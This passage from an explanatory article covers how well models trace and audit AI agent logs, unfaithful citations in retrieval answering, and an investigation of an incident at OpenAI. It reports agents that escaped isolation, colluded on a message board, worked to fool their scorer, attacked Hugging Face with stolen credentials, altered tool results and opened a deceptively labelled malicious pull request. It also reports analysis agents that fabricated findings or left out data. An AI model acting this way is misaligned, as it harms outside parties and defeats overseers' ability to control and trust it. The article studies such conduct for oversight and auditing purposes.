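| Granite proxy alone | 57.3% | 66.3% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6% | 64.1% | 27.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.5% | 45.6% | 21.4% |

The best system pointed to the wrong source for more than one question in three, on logs a person could read in a few minutes. An auditor therefore has little reason to assume that a single footnote leads to the origin of an agent's action.

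The proxy system's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6, 64.5% to 60.4%, is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 61.2–67.8% for the proxy system and 57.3–63.6% for Sonnet. When Liu and colleagues removed every question that a reviewer had flagged, the lead shrank to 70.4% against 67.9%, and Sonnet was ahead on the average of the four question types, 66.4% to 65.0%. The experiment therefore shows that models with 2 to 4 billion parameters can roughly match Sonnet 4.6 on this task, but it doesn't clearly show that they are better. It also didn't include stronger models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

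An auditor would gain more from asking for a shortlist of records than from choosing between these systems. The right source was among the Granite proxy's top three records for 77% of questions and among its top five for 87%. Reading five short records takes longer than clicking on one footnote, but the auditor would miss the source much less often.

### Results by type of question

| Question type | Proxy system, source correct | Claude Sonnet 4.6, source correct |
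|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a parameter | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Spread of a failure | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The two systems have nearly opposite weaknesses. If an auditor had used the better system for each type, about 73% of the sources would have been correct. That estimate is somewhat optimistic because it relies on knowing the results before choosing a system for each type.

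On questions about parameters, the proxy system tends to find a later use of a value instead of its origin. One customer asked a shop's agent to look up a new address in the order history. In step 12, a tool returned the address, including the ZIP code 77242. The agent used it to change a pending order in step 17 and the customer's account in step 18. Asked which step first established the ZIP code for the account change, the proxy system chose step 17, while Sonnet correctly chose step 12.

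This kind of mistake accounts for 73% of the proxy system's source errors on parameter questions. Step 17 contains the right value and would pass a quick check. But if the ZIP code were wrong, the auditor would blame the agent's earlier update and might never look at the shop's order data. The scoring formula doesn't account for which record came first. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on these questions rose from 36.5% to 45.1% when they sent every case to the resolver, even when the three proxies agreed. Giving the resolver the top five records from each proxy raised it to 51.5%, still well below Sonnet. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence when they tend to make the same mistake.

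Sonnet's errors on policy questions often came from choosing a rule that was too general. In one case, an agent confirmed a new address with the customer before saving it because a policy clause required the customer's explicit confirmation for any database change. Sonnet instead cited a sentence listing what a retail agent can help with. An auditor who opened that link could see that the sentence doesn't require confirmation, so this mistake is easier to catch than the one about the ZIP code.

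The proxy system never returned an exactly correct chain on policy questions, even when it had the right source. It returns at most four later records, regardless of how long the true chain is. When it had the right source, its F1 for the later records was 65% on policy questions and 99% on questions about the spread of failures.

Sonnet's 22.2% on the spread of failures is harder to interpret. The scores don't show whether Sonnet misunderstood these runs or started its account of the failure at a different point from the annotators, as it could have with the wrong email address.

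### What A3Bench does not measure

All the runs are simulations, and the type of question depends partly on the source of the run. Every unsafe-behaviour question uses AgentDojo, so the scores above 94% may reflect how easy AgentDojo's hidden instructions are to spot. On ATBench, another safety benchmark, the proxy method identified the source of the risk in only 39.4% of cases, though it still beat the best general-purpose model by 5.8 percentage points. The tasks differ, but the much lower score on ATBench is a good reason not to expect 95% on real incidents.

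Every question in the benchmark also has exactly one annotated source, so "no record supports this" is never the right answer. The prompt told the commercial models that each question had one source. An auditor of the refund log might ask which approval authorised the payment, when there was none. A system that has to choose a record could return R5, the queued request, and give the impression that an approval existed.

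The history H also stops at the action. If the action is the refund call in R6, H excludes the later denial in R8, the record that best shows the agent had no permission. A3Bench measures how well systems trace an action back to earlier records, which is only part of checking whether the action was allowed.

A correct source does not prove what caused the action. The confirmation clause in step 0 explains why the cancellation complied with the airline's policy, but the agent might have asked for confirmation out of habit. Likewise, an answering model may cite a record that it did not use. Liu and colleagues state that their method recovers evidence from the visible history and does not establish what happened inside the agent's model. Their results illustrate the difference, because on the runs by Qwen3.5-9B, the Granite proxies were worse than Qwen3.5-9B at reproducing the agent's actions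 but better at ranking the annotated sources.

### Finding where a failed run went wrong

Before A3Bench, developers had the related problem of finding which step caused an agent to fail a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turned this problem into a test called Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines a decisive error as a step that, if corrected, would turn the failure into a success, provided that the later steps also adjust correctly. If there are several, the earliest counts.

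Three experts spent 84 hours in total on the annotations and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them at first. The best method for naming the responsible agent was correct 53.5% of the time, but the best method for finding the exact step was correct only 14.2% of the time. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero. These tests mainly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

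Later results depend heavily on whether the researchers planted the errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple ranking method on annotated failures. It found the exact step in 91% of cases on a large set of planted errors, but in 27% and 37% on two sets of natural failures. Planted errors may also have patterns that make them easier to guess. On planted errors from agent software that was not in its training data, the method was right 49.0% of the time, while always choosing the last step would have been right 49.4% of the time.

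The A3Bench method also had modest success when applied to Who&When. It found the exact step in 15.5% of failures by a hand-built system, compared with 8.8% for the best of Zhang and colleagues' methods. On the automatically generated systems, it reached 23.8%, but their logs have at most ten steps, and random guessing scores 19.1%.

### SearchAuditor

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on much longer logs. They collected 1,243 runs in which agents searched the web and gave a wrong answer. The runs average 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, and most of that text is tool output.

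The system under test receives the question the agent was trying to answer, the agent's wrong answer and the whole run. It doesn't get the right answer or web access. It must find the critical step, the earliest decision that established the failure and that, if corrected, could still have led to a right answer. A strict score counts only the exact step. A loose score counts any step within a span that the annotator considered equally defensible. These spans average 4.3 messages.

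SearchAuditor, the team's own system, has one model examine the run in three passes. In the first, the model reads the run without a fixed procedure. In the second, it lists the conditions in the original question and traces each unsupported one back to the decision where the agent stopped checking it. In the third, it makes a short plan for answering the question and reads forward until the agent's decisions go wrong. SearchAuditor then calls the same model again to compare the three reports with log excerpts around each proposed step and decide between them.

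| Model | Best other method, strict | SearchAuditor, strict | SearchAuditor, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39.0% | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.4% | 39.9% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 36.1% | 48.4% |

These scores are not directly comparable with the lower 14.2% from 2025, because the models, tasks and runs are all different. They are not directly comparable with A3Bench either, where an auditor's question narrows the search and the logs are shorter. Even with GPT-5.5 and the loose score, SearchAuditor chose an unacceptable step in 41% of cases. It averaged 214 seconds and 276,000 input tokens per run, compared with 39 seconds and 69,000 tokens for a single reading.

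For an auditor, the most useful result is that going back to the log settled disagreements between reports better than counting how many reports agreed, which fits the finding from A3Bench's parameter questions. On a sample of 300 runs, replacing the final decision with fixed voting and tie-breaking rules lowered strict accuracy from 49.0% to 44.3%. Using three copies of the unstructured reading also lowered it, to 46.0%.

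The labels have a weakness similar to A3Bench's. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested regions where the error might be, and one annotator then decided each case, so there is no measure of how often two people would choose the same step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous. Liang and colleagues also discarded 431 of the 1,674 failed runs, which an auditor can't do with a real incident. Some of these runs had faulty questions or missing records, while others had several equally important errors and therefore no single critical step.

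In a separate experiment that did not use the labels, Liang and colleagues took failed runs by the agent Kimi-K2.6, returned to the step SearchAuditor had identified, added its advice and let the agent continue. This corrected 17.4% of the failures, compared with 9.4% when the agent started again. A general instruction to reconsider, inserted at the same step, corrected only 5.6%. The advice evidently helped, but the experiment does not show that knowing the step was useful by itself.

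Liang and colleagues studied only web searches, but an agent that searches a log for an auditor may fail in similar ways. In 23% of the failed searches, the agent never looked for the decisive evidence. More often it found relevant material and mishandled it, for example by settling on an answer too early or ignoring a condition in the question. In a quarter of all failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had already retrieved.

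## Experiments on citations to sources the model did not use

A3Bench scores the record a system returns, regardless of how the system arrived at it. A model can cite the right record without having used it to answer. It may first produce an answer from its training, or from a guess about how such tasks usually go, and then cite a record that looks close enough. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

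By their definitions, a citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the document helped cause the model to make the statement. (The "faithfulness" score that Kim and colleagues describe tests only for support, so it measures something closer to correctness.)

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model receives two documents. Document 1 begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 begins "Berlin has the best night-life". The model answers "Berlin" in every case:

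| What the model did | Document cited | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the answer from document 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Knew the answer, then saw that document 1 agreed | 1 | Yes | No |
| Knew the answer, then found the word "Berlin" in document 2 | 2 | No | No |

A reader can catch the bad citation to document 2 by opening that document. But the two answers that cite document 1 are identical, so a reader can't tell from the documents which one is faithful.

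Some systems write the answer first and then run a separate search for sources, which makes their citations unfaithful by design. When a model writes its citations along with the answer, as in Scout, the citations may or may not be faithful.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Researchers usually test for faithfulness by changing the model's input. Wallat and colleagues reason that adding irrelevant text elsewhere in the input shouldn't change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same.

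In 2024 they tried this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then added a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but the first answer had not cited it, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

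Wallat and colleagues concluded that post-rationalisation is common. They acknowledged that they tested only one model and assumed, without checking, that the added text did not change how the model produced its answers.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on smaller, open models. Their software takes four consecutive words from a cited sentence and adds them to the end of another passage. In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

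The 2024 experiment counted how often the model cited the altered passage. It had no control to show how often the model would have cited that passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan added one and subtracted:

$$\text{attributable rate}=P(\text{cited}\mid\text{words planted})-P(\text{cited}\mid\text{no words planted})$$

These are the results for their baseline model on Natural Questions:

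| Passage that receives the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 |
| From a different question | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 |
| Already cited for another sentence | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |

The last row counts a citation to the passage anywhere in the answer, and the first answer already had one by design. Without the control, the 84% rate would look like widespread post-rationalisation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence they had taken the words from, the rate was 13.0%, compared with 0% in the control.

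The control does not explain why the figure fell from 57% in 2024 to 14% in 2026. For relevant passages that the first answer did not cite, removing the planted words restores the original input, and these models always give the same answer to the same input, so the control has to be zero. Part of the gap arises because the 2024 figures cover only the 63–70% of answers that repeated the original phrase, but 57% of two-thirds is 38%, still well above 14%. The models, prompts and planted phrases also differed, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

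### Training for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan mainly asked whether models that learn to search for correct answers also learn to cite faithfully. Their baseline was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. They compared it with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other teams had made from the same model by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts many questions and a program rewards it when its final answer matches a reference.

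All four models received the same five passages per question and could not search for more. The questions came from three collections based on Wikipedia (Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID) and one based on other web text (RAGTruth), with about 500 from each. The table gives the attributable rates for relevant passages that the first answer had not cited:

| Dataset | Baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
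|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the baseline's result as about one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. The combined rate for the three is 12.9%, or about one in eight. On RAGTruth it is about one in 35, so the rate in one collection is weak evidence of the rate in another, and weaker evidence of the rate in agent logs.

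The extra training did not detectably reduce the rate for any agent. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one. Only one of the twelve comparisons with the baseline was statistically significant, and in that one R-Search was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. That difference was not significant in two alternative analyses.

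This is unsurprising, because the rewards depend on the final answer and, for R-Search, also on steps in the search. Neither agent is penalized for citing the wrong passage. However, the agents might cite differently when they do their own searching. The unfamiliar format also seems to have affected them, since Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the baseline. An auditor choosing an answering model still cannot treat a high score for correct answers as evidence that the model's citations are faithful.

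### Why the estimate may be too high or too low

The planting test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. Researchers infer from this that the original citation was unfaithful too. That inference may be wrong, because the test doesn't show where an answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right passage the first time and been misled only by the planted words.

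The estimate may also be too high because the altered passage does contain the planted words. The prompt told the models to answer using only the passages, so a model that cites a passage containing words from its answer may be following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan raise this possibility and did not check the flagged cases by hand. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, where they might have more effect on the models.

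On the other hand, the test does not detect post-rationalisation when the model finds a good source for its answer. A model that already knows the capital of Germany and always cites document 1 would pass, because adding "Berlin" to another document would not change its citation. The true rate of post-rationalisation could therefore be well above or well below one in seven.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a different test that avoids some of these problems. They replaced a date or number with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. A model that still gives the original value answered from memory. When the passages said that the first iPhone came out in 1967, one model used them and answered 1967. But when the passages gave a false year for *Smokey and the Bandit*, the same model still gave the original year, 1977, and cited three of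 the altered passages.

Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for other claims. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the presence of a citation whether the model used a source.

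These rates also depend on the details of the test. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues forgot to change the passages' titles, which gave a rate of 18.7% for Qwen2.5-7B instead of 8.2%. The rate for this model was 4.6% when they moved dates by only 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. It is sensible to reject a date that is off by two centuries, so 4.6% is probably the fairest of these estimates.

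Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on QAMPARI. Khan and Bhuyan got 9.1%, while Abbas and colleagues got 2.4%, from only three cases. They tested for different failures, and neither result is a general rate of unfaithful citation.

Abbas and colleagues also tried automatic checkers, models trained to judge whether a passage supports a claim. On Qwen2.5-7B, a checker given the cited passage had an AUC of 0.53 at identifying claims made from memory, hardly better than guessing. They attribute this to post-rationalised citations agreeing with their claims. But their edits had removed the claimed value from every passage, so none of the 35 claims from memory agreed with its source, and a text search for the claimed number would have caught them all. The result seems to show mainly that these checkers fail to detect wrong numbers.

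### Looking inside the model, or asking it

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked for the capital of Uganda twice, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant document, and copied parts of the model's internal state between the runs. Copying the state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. The model therefore seems to cite a document partly because the document and the question mention the same name.

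This matching would be unreliable in a log where hundreds of records mention the same order number. But van Dort and Heuss studied one small model and mostly very simple questions, so it is uncertain whether larger models work the same way.

An auditor could also ask the model whether it used the record. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied such reports in four models. After a model had answered, they removed or replaced the document in its stored state and asked where the answer had come from. The report never changed. When they instead replaced the stored state of the question and answer with that from another run, the report always matched the other run. So something left over from producing the answer shaped the report, rather than a new comparison of the answer with the document. This is mildly encouraging, but they selected runs in which the report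 was already as expected and do not claim that such reports are generally accurate.

### Whether an auditor should care

An auditor could reasonably object that it doesn't matter whether the answering model used the source it cites. If a tool result shows that a supervisor approved the right refund before the payment, the approval happened, even if the model guessed first and found the record later. The auditor is investigating the shop's agent and may not care how the answering model reached its conclusion.

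The objection is sound for claims that a single record can settle, but many audit claims also depend on the rest of the log. Suppose the supervisor approves a refund and then withdraws the approval, and the agent pays anyway. The approval record proves that the supervisor once approved the refund, but not that the approval was still in force when the agent paid. A model that answers on the assumption that refunds are approved may not search the log for a withdrawal.

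Faithful citations would not solve this problem. If the answering model takes its answer from the agent's self-report in R7 and cites R7, the citation is faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, but the answer is still false. For an auditor, the main danger of answering first is therefore that the model may stop searching too early or search only for evidence that agrees with its answer.

The planting and substitution experiments all concern general question answering, where models have often learned the answers in training. They have not learned the contents of an agent's log, so post-rationalisation might be rarer there. In the substitution test, 13.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from memory when the model could also give the value without the passages, compared with 2.9% when it could not.

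Still, a model can guess what a log contains from how such tasks usually go. There seems to be no published test of citation faithfulness on agent logs, but *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about guessing. The team asked seven models questions about agents' runs on customised websites without showing them the runs, and the best model answered 14.1% correctly. That probably understates how often models could guess the answers to ordinary questions, because the team told the models not to guess and had removed or rewritten many questions that models could answer from knowing the public versions of the software.

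Guessing is most harmful when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of a shop's 10,000 refunds lacked approval. A model that assumed every refund was approved, and then looked for a citation, would be right about 9,900 of them and could cite a genuine approval for each. It would be wrong about the 100 refunds that the audit was meant to find. An auditor who checked 50 answers at random would have about a 60% chance of finding no error.

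### What an early answer does to the search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether an early answer changes what a model looks for. They gave models small collections of documents about invented people and events, so training could not supply the answers. In some runs, the user's question included a wrong suggestion: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The table shows how far each rate fell, in percentage points, compared with runs that had no suggestion:

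| Model | Correct answers | Runs where the search returned contrary evidence | Runs where the model opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes bias in selecting evidence from bias in interpreting it, and both seem to occur here. The two GPT-5.6 models usually went wrong because their searches returned less contrary evidence. Such evidence often appeared in Qwen3-Next's search results, but the model did not open it. GLM-5 and Haiku opened contrary evidence about as often as before and still gave more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect, so the problem is not inevitable.

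The experiment does not fully reproduce post-rationalisation, because the wrong answer came from the user. Some models may have adopted the user's answer instead of justifying one of their own. When models gave their own first guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. But auditors often suggest an answer too, for example by asking a model to confirm that a supervisor approved a refund.

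The order of search results can also make a model more likely to answer wrongly. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the first page of results always had one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the wrong one first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with a clear effect. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, only one showed a detectable effect. In the refund log, keyword search ranks R7, which contains the agent's false statement, first.

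Evidence from scientific writing supports the same conclusion, though it is less relevant to logs. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares human citations with those that GPT-5.1 chose for the same places in a text. The sample was balanced so that a third of the human citations contrasted with the cited work. About 10% of GPT-5.1's citations did so when it had live web search, and the share was nearly the same without search.

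## The METR and Redwood Research investigation of OpenAI's agents, August 2026

In most of the experiments so far, somebody already knew the right answer. Investigators of a real incident don't have a known answer to check against, and they may have far more text to read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation in which three people gave most of the reading to models, and lists many of the models' mistakes.

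In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names an internal research model as the main driver and adds that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. The investigators estimated that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, accounted for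 the other 5%.

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At three-quarters of a word per token, a transcript of three million tokens takes about 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days could have read one such transcript and a fifth of another. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) compares the whole collection to 10,000 novels.

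### From transcript to finding

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. They chose twelve kinds of behaviour to look for, such as attacking Hugging Face, deleting messages or trying to alert a human. For each, the model read every transcript in sections and listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, with an explanation and an importance rating from 1 to 5.

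An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest. It searched some of the transcripts, sometimes sent a sub-agent to read one in full, and wrote up its conclusions with the most striking cases. The investigators read these write-ups and looked at selected passages themselves. A mistake in the first step could pass through every later step, as in a Docent plan whose last step reads only summaries.

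The analysis agents, which often directed large trees of further agents, wrote well over a thousand pages. Like the transcripts, this was too much for three people to read. For three of the twelve searches (on joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks), the investigators had no time to read and use much of the final analysis.

The investigators' resources grew with each visit:

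| Visit | Transcripts | Token limit per minute | What became possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | 40 million | Searching 10 to 30 transcripts for a behaviour |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million | Searching the whole set and estimating when actions happened |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | Tracing almost any message to the agent that wrote it |

The investigators' picture of the incident changed a lot on their third visit. Greenblatt writes in a post on X that they learned only then how the agents had divided up their projects and how much one coordinating agent had done. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had wrong at the start, including the agents' motive. She had assumed that they wanted to steal the answer keys. They had already worked out how to generate the answer to any ExploitGym task, but they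 wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made a figure for an early draft, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Readers cannot tell from a chart alone that data is missing, so this error is as hard to spot as a missing record in a cited answer. Another agent fabricated differences between two sets of transcripts, which anyone could have caught by comparing the sets. A third agent, told to look for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up but also found some real conflicts between OpenAI's agents.

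About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the audited agents had altered. The first search for deception found none of these. The investigators came across some examples during follow-up work, on the second-to-last day according to Cotra, and then wrote a search specifically for them. That search found 96 transcripts but missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so 7% is a minimum. All the alterations found were small tests and easy to recognise, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

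The wording of a search also affected its result. When the model applied a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some tampering with the scorer. Either figure could appear in an answer with accurate citations, so a reader would need the exact question to interpret the figure.

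False alarms were a problem in searches for rare behaviour. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, three to six of which were genuine. None of those agents went on to alert anyone. People could correct this count by reading all ten cases, but they could not read the tens of thousands of messages that models sorted by topic.

To sort the messages by topic, an analysis agent drew up a list of 56 topics, which the investigators call flawed, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one. Terra seemed very unreliable at separating messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer, so the investigators merged the two groups. They added the topic classification at the last minute and did not check what surrounding text Terra had received with each message.

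The sorted collection held about 110,000 messages, but the message board held little more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators think most of the excess came from messages that agents had tried and failed to post. Counting a failed attempt as a posted message is the same mistake as citing R4, where the refund agent says it will ask a supervisor, as proof that it asked. The breakdown of the agents' work by topic uses this larger collection, so its proportions are probably more reliable than its totals.

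A model asked to summarise the investigation could also cite a number correctly but mislead its reader by leaving out the caveat. In one table, Wijk and colleagues count 351 messages in which agents' scripts reported on the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers. They explain in an appendix about forty pages later that most of these are probably false positives, because agents often set off their own scripts by accident.

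### The deceptive pull request

One of OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to open a malicious draft pull request on a private Hugging Face project. It labelled the change "isolated diagnostics" and described it as temporary. An analysis agent found the case, but its write-up did not clearly state that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues call the write-up substantially misleading, although it contained no false facts as far as the published account shows.

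They then had a second analysis agent review the behaviour. It suggested that the first analysis agent might have overstated the concern, because the agent under investigation had approval from "the board" and, as far as it knew, might also have had the project owner's. The board was the message board, so the approval came from other agents in the same scheme. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job. The second reason is also weak, because an agent that uses stolen credentials and disguises its change has little basis for thinking the owner agreed.

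Checking citations would not have solved this, because a link could lead to a genuine record of the board's approval. The analysis agent's mistake was to accept the audited agents' view of who could give permission. This resembles the use of R7 as proof of a supervisor's approval, but here the analysis agent adopted the audited agents' standards as well as their statements.

The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the view of whichever agent it was reading about. They worry that this made their account too charitable about deception. The account may also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, because the agents described their own work that way. Asking the same model for a second opinion does little to protect against a bias that affects both answers.

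### How much of the incident the transcripts covered

Even a perfect reading of the first 285 transcripts would have missed most of the attack. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To find out how much this selection covered, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board, leaving out files, and had an analysis agent look for the transcript where each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysis agent found the transcripts for only three of them.

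OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six of the fifteen in the same transcripts. The first search had therefore missed half of the messages it could have found, so an analysis agent's "not found" is weak evidence that a message is absent. OpenAI also repeated the test on a larger scale. It sampled 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to the 285 transcripts. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had little reason to make its own selection look incomplete, so the estimate is fairly credible.

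For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had chosen with a simpler rule. It took every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that contained the address of the message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and told an analysis agent to search exhaustively, trying new methods whenever it failed. These were the results:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
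| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends too early | 3 |
| Found the agent, but the software had lost that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the agent that wrote a script, but not when the script sent the message | 1 |
| Did not find the agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, so the table probably counts one message twice, which makes little difference. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity. The 90% estimate matches the 93 messages. The 95% estimate is slightly too strong, because one miss in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a true share just under 95%.

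The strongest check in the investigation is that an analysis agent claiming to have found a message has to cite a particular action in a particular transcript, which a person or a program can look up. But the check covers only the main message board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through files on outside services, and an agent that took part in the attack without using the board would be missing from both the sample and the transcripts. The investigators' searches suggested that other channels carried a small minority of the communication.

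### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The order of actions within one transcript was usually clear, but the investigators had to estimate times to work out which of two agents acted first.

Agents sometimes saw the real time, for example when they ran a command that prints the date. If an agent saw the time at message a and again at message b, the estimate for a message i between them is

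$$t_i=t_a+\frac{i-a}{b-a}\,(t_b-t_a)$$

Suppose an agent sees 14:00 at message 100 and 14:10 at message 120. Message 105 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:02:30. The formula assumes that every message takes equally long. If one command between messages 100 and 105 ran for nine minutes, the true time is after 14:09.

The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. But most of these tests were easy, because known times tend to occur close together.

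OpenAI then retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' estimates were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten where they had used the formula. Twenty actions are enough to show that the method generally worked, but too few to show how often it failed badly. One search dated an apparently altered tool result to before the message board existed. The investigators think that either the time was far off, the transcript was out of order, or the agent hadn't altered anything.

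Errors of a few minutes don't affect the broad finding that the attack grew over several days, but they could affect a claim about which agent invented a technique and which copied it. In the refund log, such an error could make the supervisor's denial appear to come before the payment.

### Why spot checks were hard

The investigators tried to check the most important claims by hand, and Greenblatt writes that they asked the analysis agents to set out their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to follow. This was harder than clicking on a footnote, because the records themselves were difficult to understand. The first message on the main board reads:

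`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

The agent was asking for ideas because no other part of the program used the faulty code's output, which made its task impossible. A person who opened this record from a citation probably couldn't tell this. Even the investigators first thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually the name of a later agent that had taken over the first one's work.

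The investigators also wrote and revised much of their text outside OpenAI's offices, where they had no access to the evidence. They quote one agent's reasoning and note that they no longer know which agent it came from. Elsewhere, they join two fragments into what they believe was a single message. They also describe an agent that seemed to agree to an experiment likely to ruin its own task. Its reasoning suggests that it would go ahead, but the write-up by the analysis agent doesn't make clear whether the analysis agent confirmed that it did. Permanent record identifiers beside these passages would have let someone at OpenAI settle the questions later.

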